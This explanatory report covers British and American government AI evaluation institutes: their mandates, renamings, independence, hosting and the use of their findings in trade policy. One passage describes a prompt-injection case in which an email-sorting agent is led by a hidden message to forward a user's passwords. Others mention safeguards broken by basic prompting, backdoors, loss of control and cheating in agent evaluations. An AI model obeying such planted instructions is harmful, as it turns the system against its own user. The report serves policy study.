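# Government AI evaluation institutes: their mandates, their independence, and the use of their findings in export and trade policy

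## What government AI evaluation institutes do

An AI evaluation institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for their capabilities and risks, usually without the power to block a release. Britain founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute (US AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Several other governments run their own institutes, and an international network has linked them since 2024.

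*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the British government's reasons for testing commercial AI models. At that time, most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that built them. The companies had no common standard of quality, and nobody outside could verify their results. The department wanted a tester free of commercial pressure. It also argued that only governments can test for dangers to national security, because the tester needs very sensitive knowledge. For example, judging whether a model's answer would help somebody build a weapon requires a fair amount of knowledge about building it. This argument is a little too strong as a general claim, since the institute's own early work on cyber-attacks relied on Trail of Bits, a private security firm. It is more plausible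 where the relevant knowledge is classified.

### How an institute differs from its neighbours

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, compares AI evaluation to car safety testing. The American road-safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies, shares the data with the public and then prescribes national standards. An AI evaluation institute also runs tests, but it may or may not share the data, and it cannot prescribe standards.

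That last difference separates it from a regulator, which can order a company to do something and punish it for refusing. The British government's founding paper for its institute said that it "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and was not responsible for release decisions. A few months later, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described its role as a "secondary check" and gave developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy. The American position is similar. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis in the AI policy publication Transformer, complains that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the institute.

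A company risks less by opening its model to an institute that cannot fine it. But this weakness also means that the institute's findings have an effect only if somebody with power, such as a minister, a developer or an export-control official, acts on them.

A standards body writes methods and specifications for others to adopt when testing any model, while an evaluation institute tests particular models and reports the results. In practice the two jobs overlap. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the 2025 announcement that created CAISI, includes helping industry develop voluntary standards among the institute's tasks, and the British government has said that UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards.

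Intelligence agencies collect secrets, often covertly, and report to a small audience with security clearances. Evaluation institutes work mostly by agreement with developers or on models that anyone can obtain, and in his announcement Lutnick gave CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations. The separation is incomplete, so an institute can hold information that it will never publish. In the same announcement, Lutnick told CAISI to coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence community, and UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency.

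Private evaluators do much of the same technical work. METR and Apollo Research, two independent research organisations, supplied material for the British institute's demonstrations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Private evaluators lack a government's access to classified knowledge, and they depend on fees or grants. A public institute does not need fees or grants, but its budget and its director depend on politicians.

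### What a test measures

Three different properties go under the name of "AI safety testing", and a great deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

The British institute's 2024 account of its methods lists several kinds of capability test, which measure what a model can do. Automated question sets are broad but shallow. On the institute's set of 101 microbiology questions, accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% across models from 2021 to 2023. In red-teaming, human experts probe the model at length. Agent evaluations give the model tools, such as a web browser, and a task with many steps. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

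Uplift studies come closest to answering what a minister would ask, which is whether a model makes an attack easier. They are also laborious, and institutes often accept weaker evidence. In the Trail of Bits work, security experts broke a cyber-attack into separate tasks and judged how the models did on each. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. But the study had no comparison group of people working without a model, so it could not show how much difference the models made.

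A safeguards test measures how well a model's refusal training, filters and monitors stop it from helping with dangerous requests. Working with the company Faculty AI, the British institute found that users could break the safeguards of then-current models immediately with basic prompting, and that more sophisticated techniques took a couple of hours. For a capability test, the developer may switch the safeguards off, since refusals hide what the model knows. The same model can therefore produce an alarming report with safeguards off and a reassuring one with them on, both accurate, so readers need to know whether the safeguards were on during the test.

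A security test measures how easily an outsider can turn an AI system against its user. For example, an AI agent sorting someone's email might open a message containing hidden instructions to forward the user's passwords. If the agent obeys, the sender has hijacked it. In his announcement, Lutnick also told CAISI to check the AI of "adversaries" for backdoors, which are concealed behaviours that somebody has built into a system.

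These properties vary independently. A mediocre model may be very easy to hijack, and a highly capable one may refuse nearly everything. An official who calls a foreign model unsafe could be relying on any of the three kinds of result, which support quite different policies. Poor resistance to hijacking is a reason for a government office not to install the model, but it is little evidence of whether the model would help a terrorist.

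### Who receives the result

Testing can end in a private note to the developer, a briefing to ministers or a public report.

Little about the private note becomes public, though the developer sometimes mentions it in the technical document that accompanies a release. Transformer counted such mentions and reported that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is some evidence that UK AISI is finding more, but it is not conclusive, because the developer chooses what goes into the document.

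Briefings normally stay inside government, but a recent one became public. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter the next afternoon, when he was calling for an international agreement on AI. The letter came out when it did because the timing suited him. Burnham also quoted it to a parliamentary committee. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (The Straits Times) reported him as saying that the institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. Politicians do not always keep such caveats when they quote an institute's advice, but Burnham did.

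Of these products, only public reports are routinely open to outside examination. For example, the AI Security Institute compared the cyber skills of models that anyone can download with those of closed models, which companies do not release for download. It found that two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

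### Open weights, distillation and early access

An *open-weight* model is one that can be downloaded because its developer has published the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An institute can run such a model on its own computers without asking permission, and so can a university or rival company that doubts the institute's result. An institute can test a closed model through the public product, as any customer can, but it needs an agreement with the developer for deeper access.

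The most valuable agreements allow *pre-deployment evaluation*, the testing of a model before its public release, while the developer can still fix the problems testers find. The AI Security Institute lists this access among its main resources. Developers grant it voluntarily, which gives them some influence over what the institute tests and when.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do it with their own models, to make a small, cheap model imitate a large, expensive one. Disputes arise when a company covertly distills a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms of service. Distillation comes up in trade policy because it may explain a foreign developer's results. If a Chinese model is good because its makers copied an American model's answers, controls on chips alone may not hold them back. A capability test measures how well a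 model performs but does not show where that performance came from.

### The Commerce Department and its export powers

The American institute sits in the Department of Commerce, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a measurement agency. Its work on AI, as NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency revised in September 2026, describes it, consists of research, testing, guidelines and standards. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

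The Department of Commerce contains both NIST, which does measurement work, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's 2025 announcement named BIS among the bureaus that CAISI would regularly work with.

An *export control* is a rule that restricts sending particular goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign parties. A *licence* is the government's written permission to make a transfer that the rule would otherwise forbid. Berkeley Lab's staff guide, *Export control considerations for entities on BIS Entity List*, explains licences similarly.

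The Entity List names foreign parties to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. According to the *Entity List FAQs* (2016) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), these parties can be businesses, research institutions, government bodies or individuals. BIS often reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial, so a listed company should expect not to receive the items. The regulation covers parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against American national security or foreign policy interests. Because this test concerns a party's activities, a report that a company's model writes good code or resists hijacking badly does not by itself meet it.

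There is a sensible case for keeping CAISI in the Commerce Department with BIS, the bureau that administers export controls. Officials who restrict a technology should understand it, and BIS might never read the work of an institute in another department. But sharing a department does not guarantee influence. When Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June 2026, CAISI was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. The case against the arrangement is that Commerce exists to promote American business, so it may care about more than whether a test result is accurate.

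### Three senses of independence

Nearly every institute claims to be independent. The British one called itself "an independent evaluator" in the same 2024 document that described it as part of a government department. The Associated Press called CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department while reporting, from two unnamed former officials, that the administration had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Independence can mean the freedom to choose what to test, to reach its own findings, or to publish them, and an institute can have any one of these freedoms without the others.

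Independence in choosing what to test matters because accurate results can still mislead if the selection is lopsided. The British institute said in 2024 that it could not test every model and would choose by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely accessible the model would be. Because the institute stated its criteria, outsiders can check its choices against them. CAISI's instructions from the Secretary also cover American systems, but they single out "adversary" systems for scrutiny of security flaws and foreign influence. An institute that tests only Chinese models for a flaw cannot show whether other models have it too.

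*Independence in reaching the finding* covers the choice of method, the models picked for comparison and the wording of the conclusion. Outsiders can check it only if they can see the method. The British institute keeps the details of its methodology confidential to prevent manipulation, which is reasonable because a developer who knew the questions could train a model on the answers. But the public then has to trust the institute. In the American case, critics told the Associated Press they worried that somebody could alter or mute the findings to please the technology industry. Their worry is about what the new reporting line makes possible, and is not evidence that anybody has done this.

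*Independence in publishing* is the easiest kind to lose, because an official can restrict what an institute publishes without changing any results. The British institute has promised to publish only a selection of its findings. According to ABC News, CAISSI had stopped publishing its research altogether by November 2026.

Selective publication can remove most of the evidence a report provides, even when the report is honest. Suppose, for illustration, that a test gives the right verdict nine times in ten, for safe and dangerous models alike. An adverse report is then nine times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, which is strong evidence. Now suppose that officials order five such tests, with independent errors, and release one adverse result without mentioning the other four. A safe model will fail at least one of the five tests about 41% of the time, and a dangerous model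 will almost always do so. The published report is therefore only about 2.4 times as likely if the model is dangerous.

Officials with an interest in the outcome have a motive for that kind of selection. Commerce has stated its interest publicly. In his announcement, Lutnick told CAISI to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. It is less clear which findings would serve that interest. The department gains from a report that a Chinese model is weak or insecure if it wants foreign buyers to choose American models, but from a report that the model is alarmingly good if it wants tighter controls on chips. It may also prefer to hear little about the dangers of American products. Readers therefore can't discount every finding by a fixed amount in a known direction.

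## Setting the mandate, and what a change of name alters

Neither the British nor the American institute began with legislation. Ministers and officials wrote the mandates in policy papers and press releases, so their successors could rewrite them without a vote. Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, but an institute's name and the list of tasks its staff work from do not always change together.

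### The American institute under President Biden

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on 30 October 2023, according to the notes to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The opening section of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* lists a wide range of harms: fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, damage to workers and to competition, and risks to national security. Within days the Commerce Department announced US AISI, to be hosted by NIST. The department wanted it to help write standards for testing AI models, develop ways of authenticating AI-generated content, and give researchers somewhere to test for new risks.

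Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, described similar aims in March 2024. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, she stressed watermarking AI-generated content, so that people can tell it from human work, and reducing the risks of models. The institute also talked to allied governments about fair conditions for companies that operate abroad.

The institute's published work was narrower than Biden's list of harms. NIST's record of the period includes two drafts of guidance for developers on managing risks from their models, a study of AI agents, and joint pre-deployment tests with UK AISI. In November 2024 the institute set up a task force on national-security testing with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. So it was spending much of its effort on security before Donald Trump returned to office, and some of what people later credited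 to him, or blamed him for, had begun under Biden.

Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week. The institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had created it. It kept its old name for more than four months.

### The June 2025 rewriting

The institute's new name nearly kept the word "safety". On 29 May 2025 Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) that the change was days away, and that an early draft of the press release left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. At an awards ceremony two days earlier, Lutnick had said there needed to be a place where people could ask, "Is this a safe model?" He promised voluntary checks and no regulation, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

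The new name Lutnick announced on 3 June dropped the word "safety", and he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. It is hard to tell from this what he wanted the testers to do differently, because US AISI had never been able to regulate anyone, but his list of tasks is more informative.

Lutnick's Commerce Department statement first makes CAISI the main government contact for companies that want testing or joint research on commercial AI. Companies already had a contact in US AISI, which had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. But Lutnick presents CAISI's six tasks as ways to fill this role, which puts service to industry first.

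Three of CAISI's six tasks largely continue earlier work. CAISI would write guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards, though the guidelines would now concern the security of AI systems. It would coordinate with other agencies, as the 2024 task force had done. It would also make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks. Lutnick asked that this last task focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

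Those examples leave out loss of control, the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. In 2025 an official could have argued that CAISI shouldn't spend time on this danger because nobody had demonstrated it on a serious scale. Lutnick's wording is consistent with excluding loss of control but doesn't require it, since "such as" leaves the list open.

The other three tasks changed the institute more. One is to compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, and to assess the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. Whether Brazilian banks are switching to a Chinese model, for example, is a question about markets, and the answer does not help anyone decide whether the model is dangerous. Another is to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems. This is an ordinary safety question,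 because a model with a backdoor is a real problem for a hospital that installs it, but the task covers only adversaries' models.

The last task is to represent American interests abroad against burdensome regulation. Nextgov described this as a new international focus. It is not entirely new, since earlier talks with allies covered fair conditions for companies, but opposing other governments' rules is advocacy. An institute that tests American models and also argues abroad for lighter rules on them has a reason to avoid publishing results that a foreign regulator could cite against it.

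Nothing in Lutnick's six tasks concerns discrimination, disinformation or the authentication of AI-generated content.

### Tasks added without a new name

On 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of policies for federal agencies. The plan gives CAISI several tasks that Lutnick had already set, such as working with American developers to test frontier models for national-security risks and checking adversaries' systems for backdoors.

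The plan gives CAISI one new task, which is to study frontier models from China for censorship and for agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and to publish the results where appropriate. This adds political content as a fourth property to test, alongside capability, safeguards and security, and the plan calls for this test only on Chinese models.

The plan also includes work that almost anyone would call safety work. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation by two NIST staff members, one of them from CAISI, sets out the plan's instructions on incident response. The people who run hospitals or power grids should have a procedure ready before an AI system fails, so the plan has NIST, including CAISI, work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in standards and response frameworks.

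CAISI may not have enough money to carry out the tasks the plan gives it. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that CAISI would need at least $84 million a year for the plan's tasks on AI readiness, more than five times what IFP gave as CAISI's operating budget.

In early 2026 CAISI began working on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. NIST says the initiative aims for confident adoption, secure operation on the user's behalf, and interoperability between agents from different companies. Confident adoption and interoperability help the industry sell agents. The work on secure operation continues research on agents that US AISI had begun before the change of name.

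CAISI also signed an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. Smith (2026), in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*, reported that the agreement supports USAi, a platform where agencies try out and compare AI tools. CAISI agreed to provide ways to measure how a tool performs in real government work, including its security and reliability. It would also write guidelines for assessing a tool before an agency deploys it and help agencies measure its performance afterwards. An agency may deploy a tool long after the developer has released it to the public.

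This agreement could matter more than it looks, because a government buyer can act on a test result by choosing a different product. CAISI is supplying methods for agencies to use in their own assessments, but it did not gain a veto over what they buy.

### Autumn 2026: from "AI" to "SI"

The third American name came out of a campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. On 29 September he signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their websites, reports and letters, as far as the law allows.

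In the order, Trump justified the change of name by pointing to the technology's growing capabilities. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which printed the order in full, attributed the change to AI's unpopularity and cited a poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails.

The institute was probably renamed under the order, though the order's text never mentions it. The dates are consistent with this. NIST revised its general page on AI, now titled "Super intelligence", on the afternoon of 30 September, and by 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* was using the name CAISSI. The renaming therefore most likely happened between those dates, apparently without a statement like Lutnick's in 2025. The new name adds "Advancing" and puts innovation ahead of standards, so the change went beyond replacing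 "AI" with "SI", which would have produced "Center for SI Standards and Innovation".

The center's tasks hardly changed with its name. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's statement, in the same order, with "AI" changed to "SI" throughout. It also replaces his reference to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory with "NIST staff".

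The new task list also has nothing equivalent to Lutnick's sentence about working with BIS, the export-control bureau. This is only weak evidence that cooperation with BIS has ended, because in 2025 the sentence appeared in a closing paragraph, outside the six tasks that the new page reproduces.

In Trump's order, "super intelligence" covers exactly the technologies in the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, which is broad enough to include software that recommends films. In most writing on the subject, the term means a system far more capable than humans at nearly everything, so it can mislead readers about what the institute tests. The renaming did not narrow CAISSI's remit to superhuman systems, and it is not evidence that such systems exist.

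The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and assess whether it should replace the old definition of AI. If Congress adopted a definition that covered only the most capable systems, the same six tasks would apply to fewer models.

In the meantime, the main effect is inconvenience. Agencies need not alter historical documents, so NIST's page for CAISSI links to an assessment under the name CAISI. Anyone looking for all of the institute's work must search under three names. Relabelling also takes staff time. Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, used internal documents and recordings to describe how senior officials at NASA pressed employees to speed up the same change there. CAISSI is smaller than NASA and has less staff time to spare for this.

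### The British institute

The British government set up a Foundation Model Taskforce in spring 2023 and soon renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its work included safety research, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. In November 2023 the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. Under the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute took over the safety research and testing, while the department kept the other work. The institute therefore began without a duty to help the industry grow, the kind of duty Lutnick gave CAISI in the American name change of 2025.

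The founding paper set broad priorities for the institute's testing: dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons and cyber-attacks; effects on society, including biased outputs; the security of AI systems; and loss of control. The institute would also do basic research and share information with other governments and outside researchers.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name, AI Security Institute, on 14 February 2025. He added a team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and promised closer ties with the government's defence and security bodies. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said its work would not change. The founding paper lists bias among the things to test, so his claim can be roughly right only if staff had spent little time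 on bias.

The record since then mostly supports him. UK AISI has continued to test models for cyber and biological dangers and to attack developers' safeguards, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, stayed on after the change of name. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems reliably do what their designers intend. This research concerns models that misbehave without any criminal involved, so an institute that had narrowed its work to ordinary crime and espionage would have had little reason to fund it.

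### The changes side by side

The table sets out what each rewriting did to the tasks, including two American rounds in which the name stayed the same.

| Change | Kept | Added | Removed, or no longer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, November 2023: Frontier AI Taskforce to AI Safety Institute | Safety research; testing of advanced models | Sharing information with other governments and researchers | Finding public-sector uses for AI; strengthening British AI capabilities |
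| UK, February 2025: AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute | Tests for weapons and cyber dangers; safeguards tests; loss-of-control research | Criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Focus on bias |
| US, June 2025: US AISI to CAISI | Guidelines and voluntary standards; agreements with developers; national-security tests; coordination with other agencies | Main contact point for industry; comparisons with adversary systems; assessments of competition; search for flaws and foreign influence in adversary systems; opposition to foreign regulation | Authentication of AI-generated content; the wider social harms in Biden's order |
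| US, July 2025: AI Action Plan, same name | All six tasks of June 2025 | Tests of Chinese models for censorship and party positions; incident response | Nothing |
| US, early 2026: new projects, same name | All six tasks | Standards for AI agents; evaluation methods for federal buyers | Nothing |
| US, autumn 2026: CAISI to CAISSI | All six tasks, with "SI" for "AI" | Nothing | Mention of the Information Technology Laboratory |

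### Was the American renaming cosmetic?

People disagreed from the first week about how much the new name changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's primary role as more or less the same, and grouped the change with other Biden-era activities that had continued under Trump. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcoming a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". Carson's group was asking for more resources and authority for CAISI, which gave it a reason to respond favorably.

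By contrast, Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* describes the change as a sharp shift from curbing risks to competing with foreign rivals. It exaggerates the contrast by saying that the old institute curbed risks through regulation, because US AISI had no regulatory power.

All of these were forecasts based on a press release. The institute's output since then is better evidence, and it supports the view that the change of name was cosmetic much more strongly for autumn 2026 than for June 2025.

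Much of what CAISI published after June 2025 could have come from US AISI. NIST lists a report on the statistics of evaluating language models, another on practices and open problems reported by practitioners, and a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. NIST's later list includes another joint test with UK AISI, and CAISI's research blog has a post about cheating in evaluations of AI agents. Work of this kind gives American companies little advantage over Chinese ones, because Chinese laboratories can use a statistical method as easily as American ones can.

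The reports on particular models did change after the renaming. The models that US AISI tested jointly with UK AISI were American, from Anthropic and OpenAI. Those that CAISI has publicly assessed on its own include GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and several models from DeepSeek, also Chinese, among them DeepSeek V4 Pro. This fits the tasks that Lutnick and the Action Plan added.

Part of the shift has an innocent explanation. The Chinese models are open-weight, so CAISI needs no agreement to test them, whereas its results on closed American models may go privately to the developer. The public list therefore probably overstates how far testing has shifted towards Chinese models. I don't think this explains the whole shift, because American companies also release open-weight models, and NIST's lists include no American model alongside the Chinese ones.

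US AISI ran a consortium of companies and researchers devoted to responsible AI development. According to NIST, the consortium will now focus on innovation and adoption, although its six task groups still work on measurement and evaluation.

The June 2025 rewriting changed what the institute does, at least in public. But "an instrument of competition" is too strong for a body that kept its methods research and its joint testing with Britain. The Trump administration may not see much of a distinction here anyway. Trump's order of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026) has a single statement of policy that covers both defending computer systems against attack and protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries.

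It helps to know which task a given report serves. A measurement of a Chinese model's skill at cyber-attacks belongs to the work the institute has done since Biden's time, and readers can judge it by the quality of the test. A finding that the same model repeats Communist Party positions addresses a question the White House added in July 2025, and a finding that foreign customers are adopting the model addresses one of Lutnick's. Either finding may be accurate, but neither is evidence of whether the model is dangerous in the sense US AISI was founded to study.

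Events later in 2026 do not fit either reading well. ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why the institute had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. If the administration had wanted CAISI mainly for use against Chinese competitors, it would have had little reason to stop publishing assessments of Chinese models. NIST has still announced new CAISSI guidance since then, on preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI systems. The title includes "Super Intelligence", which dates the guidance to after the vocabulary order. The halt therefore seems to have affected assessments of models more than general guidance.

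ABC News also reported departures from the institute, which had no permanent director in November 2026. By then, the six tasks on its website had almost the same wording as in June 2025, but comparing the two lists does not show how many people are left to carry out the tasks.

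## Choosing the host department, the budget and the reporting line

Every evaluation institute has a parent body that appoints its director, pays its staff and receives its findings before the public does. Most governments have put their institutes inside an existing ministry or agency, which is much quicker than creating a new body by law. This arrangement left the American institute vulnerable. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and by November its staff were reporting informally to the White House.

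### What speaks for each kind of host

A measurement agency such as NIST is a good host if accurate measurement is the main concern. Its staff know how to estimate errors and write methods that others can repeat, and its laboratories review publications before release. Companies also have little to fear from it, as NIST's *artificial intelligence*, a page on the agency's work, describes its guidelines and standards as voluntary. The drawback is that an institute inside NIST is far from the top of government. Its head answers to NIST's director, who answers to the Commerce Secretary, and either of them can block an unwelcome finding.

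Britain put UK AISI directly inside its technology department, which removes one of those layers. According to Transformer, UK AISI has more influence across its government than the American institute has in Washington, and it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. But a technology or trade ministry usually has the job of helping companies grow. For this reason, some members of Congress have discussed moving the American institute from Commerce to the department of Energy, State or War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department).

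The Energy Department has national-security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the State Department has diplomats. The War Department knows how armies would use the models, but it is also a customer for them, and customers sometimes have disputes with their suppliers. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* describes the department's AI office as working towards an "SI-First" military. In February 2026, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. If the institute had belonged to the Pentagon then, a bad result for an Anthropic model would have looked like retaliation, even if the test was sound.

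The office of a president or prime minister can make other departments listen and settle disputes between them, such as one between an intelligence agency and a trade ministry. But its senior staff change with the government and have elections to think about, so outsiders will find it hard to tell the institute's test results from statements of policy.

An arm's-length research institute, such as a university centre, can often pay more than the civil service and give its researchers more freedom to publish. But it still depends on the government to renew its grant or contract, and its staff may lack clearance for classified work.

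Only a regulator can insist on access to a closed model. The European Union's AI Office is the main example. But companies become guarded with a regulator, because anything they tell it might later support a fine.

The table shows the arrangements under which governments set up their institutes. "Voluntary" means that a developer can refuse to give the institute access.

| Body | Host | Legal basis | Powers over developers | Budget |
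|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | Technology department | Government decision | Voluntary | Roughly $80–90 million a year |
| US: CAISSI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Government decision | Voluntary | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the industry ministry | Government decision | Voluntary | Through the host agency |
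| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state research institute | Government decision; later the AI Basic Act | Voluntary | Through ETRI |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation | Voluntary | Through the centre |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | Innovation ministry | Government decision | Voluntary | C$50 million over five years |
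| France: INESIA | Steered by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Government decision; no legal personality | Voluntary | Through its member bodies |
| India: AI Safety Institute | Electronics and IT ministry, with work spread across universities | Government decision | Voluntary | Through the national AI programme |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | Industry department | Government decision | Voluntary | A$29.9 million at launch |
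| EU: AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision; AI Act | Commission can demand information, test general-purpose models and fine providers | Through the Commission |

Nine of the ten institutes depend on developers' consent, although their hosts range from a university to a prime minister's secretariat. The host therefore has little effect on what an institute can demand from a company, but more on its budget, who can dismiss its director and who sees a finding first. Legal status does not necessarily give an institute legal power either, since Korea's statute covers its institute without making it a regulator.

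### Whether CAISSI is still inside NIST

CAISSI was still part of NIST in November 2026, although ABC News described it that month as an independent division of the Commerce Department, which might suggest otherwise. The same article mentions that the center's acting director was also the head of its "parent institute". This was Arvind Raman, the director of NIST. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), "NIST CAISSI" asked the public on 24 November to comment on a draft document.

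"Independent" therefore describes at most a custom of not interfering with the testers, rather than legal separation, and that custom is easier to break than a law would be.

### Two directors gone by July

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and left after four days. ABC News reported that he was fired. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post account in which officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also traces the decision to the White House and attributes it partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. That NIST apparently did not make the decision matters more than whether Burns was fired or resigned on request.

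A reasonable argument against appointing someone like Burns is that a director who judges a former employer's models has a conflict of interest, especially if he still owns shares in the company. The usual remedy is for the director to sell the shares and let a deputy handle that company's models. The administration does not seem to have objected to former laboratory staff in general, because Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, was still the institute's head of AI safety in July. This suggests that the objection was to Anthropic in particular, although the comparison is imperfect because Christiano joined under Biden and held a less senior post.

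Chris Fall, a more conventional choice, replaced Burns the same month. He had held posts at the Energy Department, where he ran the Office of Science in Trump's first term, and had spent three years as a vice president of MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Bennet reports that, according to an official, everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim. This is possible, but the department's April statement did not sound like the announcement of an interim appointment. It credited Fall with "the scientific leadership needed to ensure America leads the world" in evaluating frontier models, as quoted in Financial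 Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*.

Fall resigned a few weeks after Commerce lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, while officials were debating restrictions on Chinese ones. Nothing public shows that these disputes caused his resignation. There is better evidence that CAISI lost influence while he ran it. NDTV reported that in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a program for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. Commerce and Homeland Security were among the participants, but CAISI was not, although finding such vulnerabilities is close to the center of its own work.

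Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. Bennet reported in July that he had spent recent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent job, which was still vacant in November. Raman is qualified, but he also has the rest of NIST to run. While he holds both jobs, the institute has no separate head who can disagree with NIST's director on its behalf.

### The line to the White House

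The evidence for the new reporting line comes from two former officials who knew of the discussions and spoke to the Associated Press anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The article does not name the White House office.

CNA's headline in October made the stronger claim that officials of the testing agency were "to move to White House". Some individuals may have moved, but NIST's notice of 24 November shows that the institute had not.

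One candidate for the unnamed office is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House sent a statement that mentioned the Force but did not answer the specific questions. This is weak evidence, since a press office might send the same statement in reply to any question about AI.

If the Force is the office in question, the new reporting line bypasses the Commerce Department. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and none of its leaders comes from Commerce. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names them as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the government's personnel office.

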